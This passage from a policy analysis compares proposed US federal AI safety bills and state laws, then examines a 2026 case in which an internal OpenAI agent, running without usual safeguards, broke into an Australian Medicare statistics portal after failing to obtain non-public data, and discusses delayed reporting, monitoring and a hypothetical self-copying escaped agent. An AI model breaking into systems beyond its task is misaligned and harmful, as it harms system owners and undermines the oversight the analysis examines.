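| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July and since revised | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft of December 2 |
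| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside AI companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |

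None of these bills is law. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump has rejected new safeguards and could veto a bill.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that officials already have an informal say over releases. A formal system would at least let developers know the rules and challenge a refusal.

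The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the bills. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so the bill combines regulation with liability, as Shavell recommended. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and his co-authors see delay as the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

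The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a high threshold can limit a regulator. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the bill defined catastrophic risk to include a single incident causing at least $1 billion in property damage. The government could issue an emergency order only if such a risk was present or impending.

Anthropic has proposed a similar limit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that the company showed to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Anthropic calls its policies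 sensible, while Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the dollar figure. A model with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $10 billion a year, but a court could still find that such an unlikely disaster is not imminent. Requiring imminence prevents many false alarms, but it would also let through risks that are improbable in any given year yet important because the potential damage is so large.

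### The state laws underneath

California's legislature passed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025. The law mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California's choices could affect other places because the state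 is putting its law into practice while other governments are still designing theirs.

All three federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place. This is a large change from a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian portal

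A breach in 2026 tests both systems. On June 19, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

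Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed the agency that runs the site, at an address meant for tips from the public. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept any access.

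Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. His government now plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027.

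### Who would have acted, and when?

Before June 19, almost no regulator would have had a chance to prevent the breach. The agent was internal, so a licence for public releases would not have covered it. The EU's AI Office had no enforcement powers yet, and even with them it would have faced the dispute about testing. Only the SAFE AI Act, with its tests before internal use, would clearly have given a regulator that chance.

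Even that chance might have been small. If an agent breaks into a website once in a million runs, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of catching a break-in, while a billion runs would produce about 1,000 of them. Testing before release works better for behaviour that is common or that evaluators know how to provoke. To catch rare misbehaviour, a developer has to monitor its agents while they work.

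Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and another four before it told Australia. Incident-reporting laws would have shortened only the second delay. The table assumes that each deadline runs from August 12 and that the breach counts as a reportable incident.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours | August 15 |
| EU code of practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | August 17 |
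| California's SB 53 | 15 days | August 27 |
| What OpenAI did | No deadline applied | September 10 |

The second assumption is doubtful in some cases. Under SB 53, developers generally must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, but the code is voluntary, and lawyers could argue about whether this breach was serious. The FRONTIER Act fits best because three of its four reporting triggers do not require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

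None of these reports would have gone to Australia. An American or European regulator would have had to pass the news on, adding another step that could fail.

Once they learned of the breach, regulators would have had different powers. The AI Office could investigate and impose a fine, if the EU AI Act applies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would probably have received a report but been unable to issue an emergency order, because the damage from breaching a statistics site is far below the $1 billion threshold. The SAFE AI Act would have made OpenAI liable for its agent's unintended action.

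Ordinary damages would have been small, covering little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the site. They would not have reflected the risk of a similar agent breaking into something more important, unless a court could also charge for that risk, as Weil proposes. Europe's new product liability rules would not have helped either, because a government cannot claim under them and OpenAI had not put the agent on the market.

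### If the safeguards fail

This breach did little damage, so the delay was mostly embarrassing. But if an escaped agent had copied itself and the number of affected computers had doubled every week, about 3,700 times as many would have been affected by September 10 as on the first day. If OpenAI had reported the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the number would have been about 280 times the first day's by the time it reported, which might still have been too late. If OpenAI had discovered the breach within a week and reported it three days later, the number would have been less than three times the first day's.

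Rapid detection therefore matters more than a strict reporting deadline, and most of the proposed safeguards depend on it. A regulator cannot act on a report that nobody has written, auditors may see only what the developer recorded, and courts need a victim who knows about the harm. A developer's failure to notice an incident could therefore disable all three at once. Such failures may be frequent, since companies themselves detected few of Mumtaz and colleagues' 480 incidents. Victims are a partly independent safeguard, but Australia's agency had not noticed the break-in either.

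A developer might also notice a breach and stay silent. If disclosure would cost it $20 million in lost business, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 1.3%. Whistleblower protection raises that chance, and evaluators working inside the company would too.

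Regulators can fail as well. All three bills rely on the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business and so has the same kind of conflict of interest as the old offshore drilling regulator. A Commerce Secretary who shares Trump's dislike of new safeguards might never use an emergency power. State laws could then be a backup, because California's governor does not answer to the president.

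Outside evaluators may be lenient to keep developers' business. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time, just as cyber insurance customers switched to more lenient insurers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether evaluators remained independent. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff instead, although working inside the companies could make them easier to capture. Insurers could have provided another reason to monitor agents, but they have been withdrawing from covering AI.

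### The cost of more law

Opponents of regulation worry most about false alarms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state rules for frontier AI because it fears they will overregulate and discourage development. Careful checks also delay a model's benefits. If a model is worth $50 billion a year, a one-month review costs about $4.2 billion.

A month's review is worth its cost only if it prevents enough harm. For a possible $10 trillion disaster, it would have to lower the chance of disaster by about 0.04 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, the reduction would have to be about four percentage points, which few reviews could achieve. It would therefore be wasteful to require a licence for every model, though a requirement limited to the few that could cause a catastrophe might be well worth its cost.

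The bills' supporters use a similar argument. Scott Franklin, a Republican who cosponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focused on a handful of companies. Its requirements varied with the developer's size. That keeps the cost down, but a small company with a dangerous model could escape the strictest rules.

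### Fifty states or one federal rule

Companies also fear having to follow different rules in every state. The July version of the FRONTIER Act promised uniform national standards to avoid this, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. If a federal agency and three states could each veto a model, and each independently vetoed 10% of safe models by mistake, about 34% of safe models would face at least one veto.

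But the existing state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, so complying with several of them means extra paperwork rather than more chances of a ban. A federal law could prevent most of that extra paperwork by letting one report satisfy every state. The argument against a patchwork of state laws will be stronger if states start to require licences.

The June draft went much further and would have let the federal government freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An administration that preferred not to enforce the law could then have stopped states from enforcing it. Critics called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry.

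Its opponents want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act a "floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would accept limits on state law only if the federal system were strong, and only for narrow functions such as testing models for catastrophic risk. It also opposes immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply with federal rules.

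ARI's position makes sense if state and federal regulators fail for different reasons. But if every regulator relied on the same reports from the same developers, the states would add much less protection than one would expect from their number.

### Rules before anyone knows how to test

The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to do what the laws require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require evaluations of severe risks, comparable safety reports and outside audits. A rule written before the methods for these exist might make companies spend money on tests that reveal little, and give everyone else false confidence in the results.

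The alternatives also have this problem. The September accord relies on auditors who have no better methods, and courts would have the same difficulty in negligence cases. Waiting for better tests leaves developers to judge their own models, as Boeing judged its software.

More than a dozen organisations, including ARI (2026) and Consumer Reports, told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The summer's incidents support their claim about voluntary commitments, because outsiders learned of the breaches only after the companies chose to look for them and disclose them.

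Congress could immediately require developers to monitor their agents, keep records and give evaluators access, while an agency develops tests that a model must pass. The SAFE AI Act would let the agency write the standards and change them as the technology changes. Its 18-month delay would give officials time to develop better tests, but a developer could train and use several new models internally before the rules took effect. Until then, the government's main protection would be an emergency order, which officials could issue in time only if somebody told them what the models were doing.
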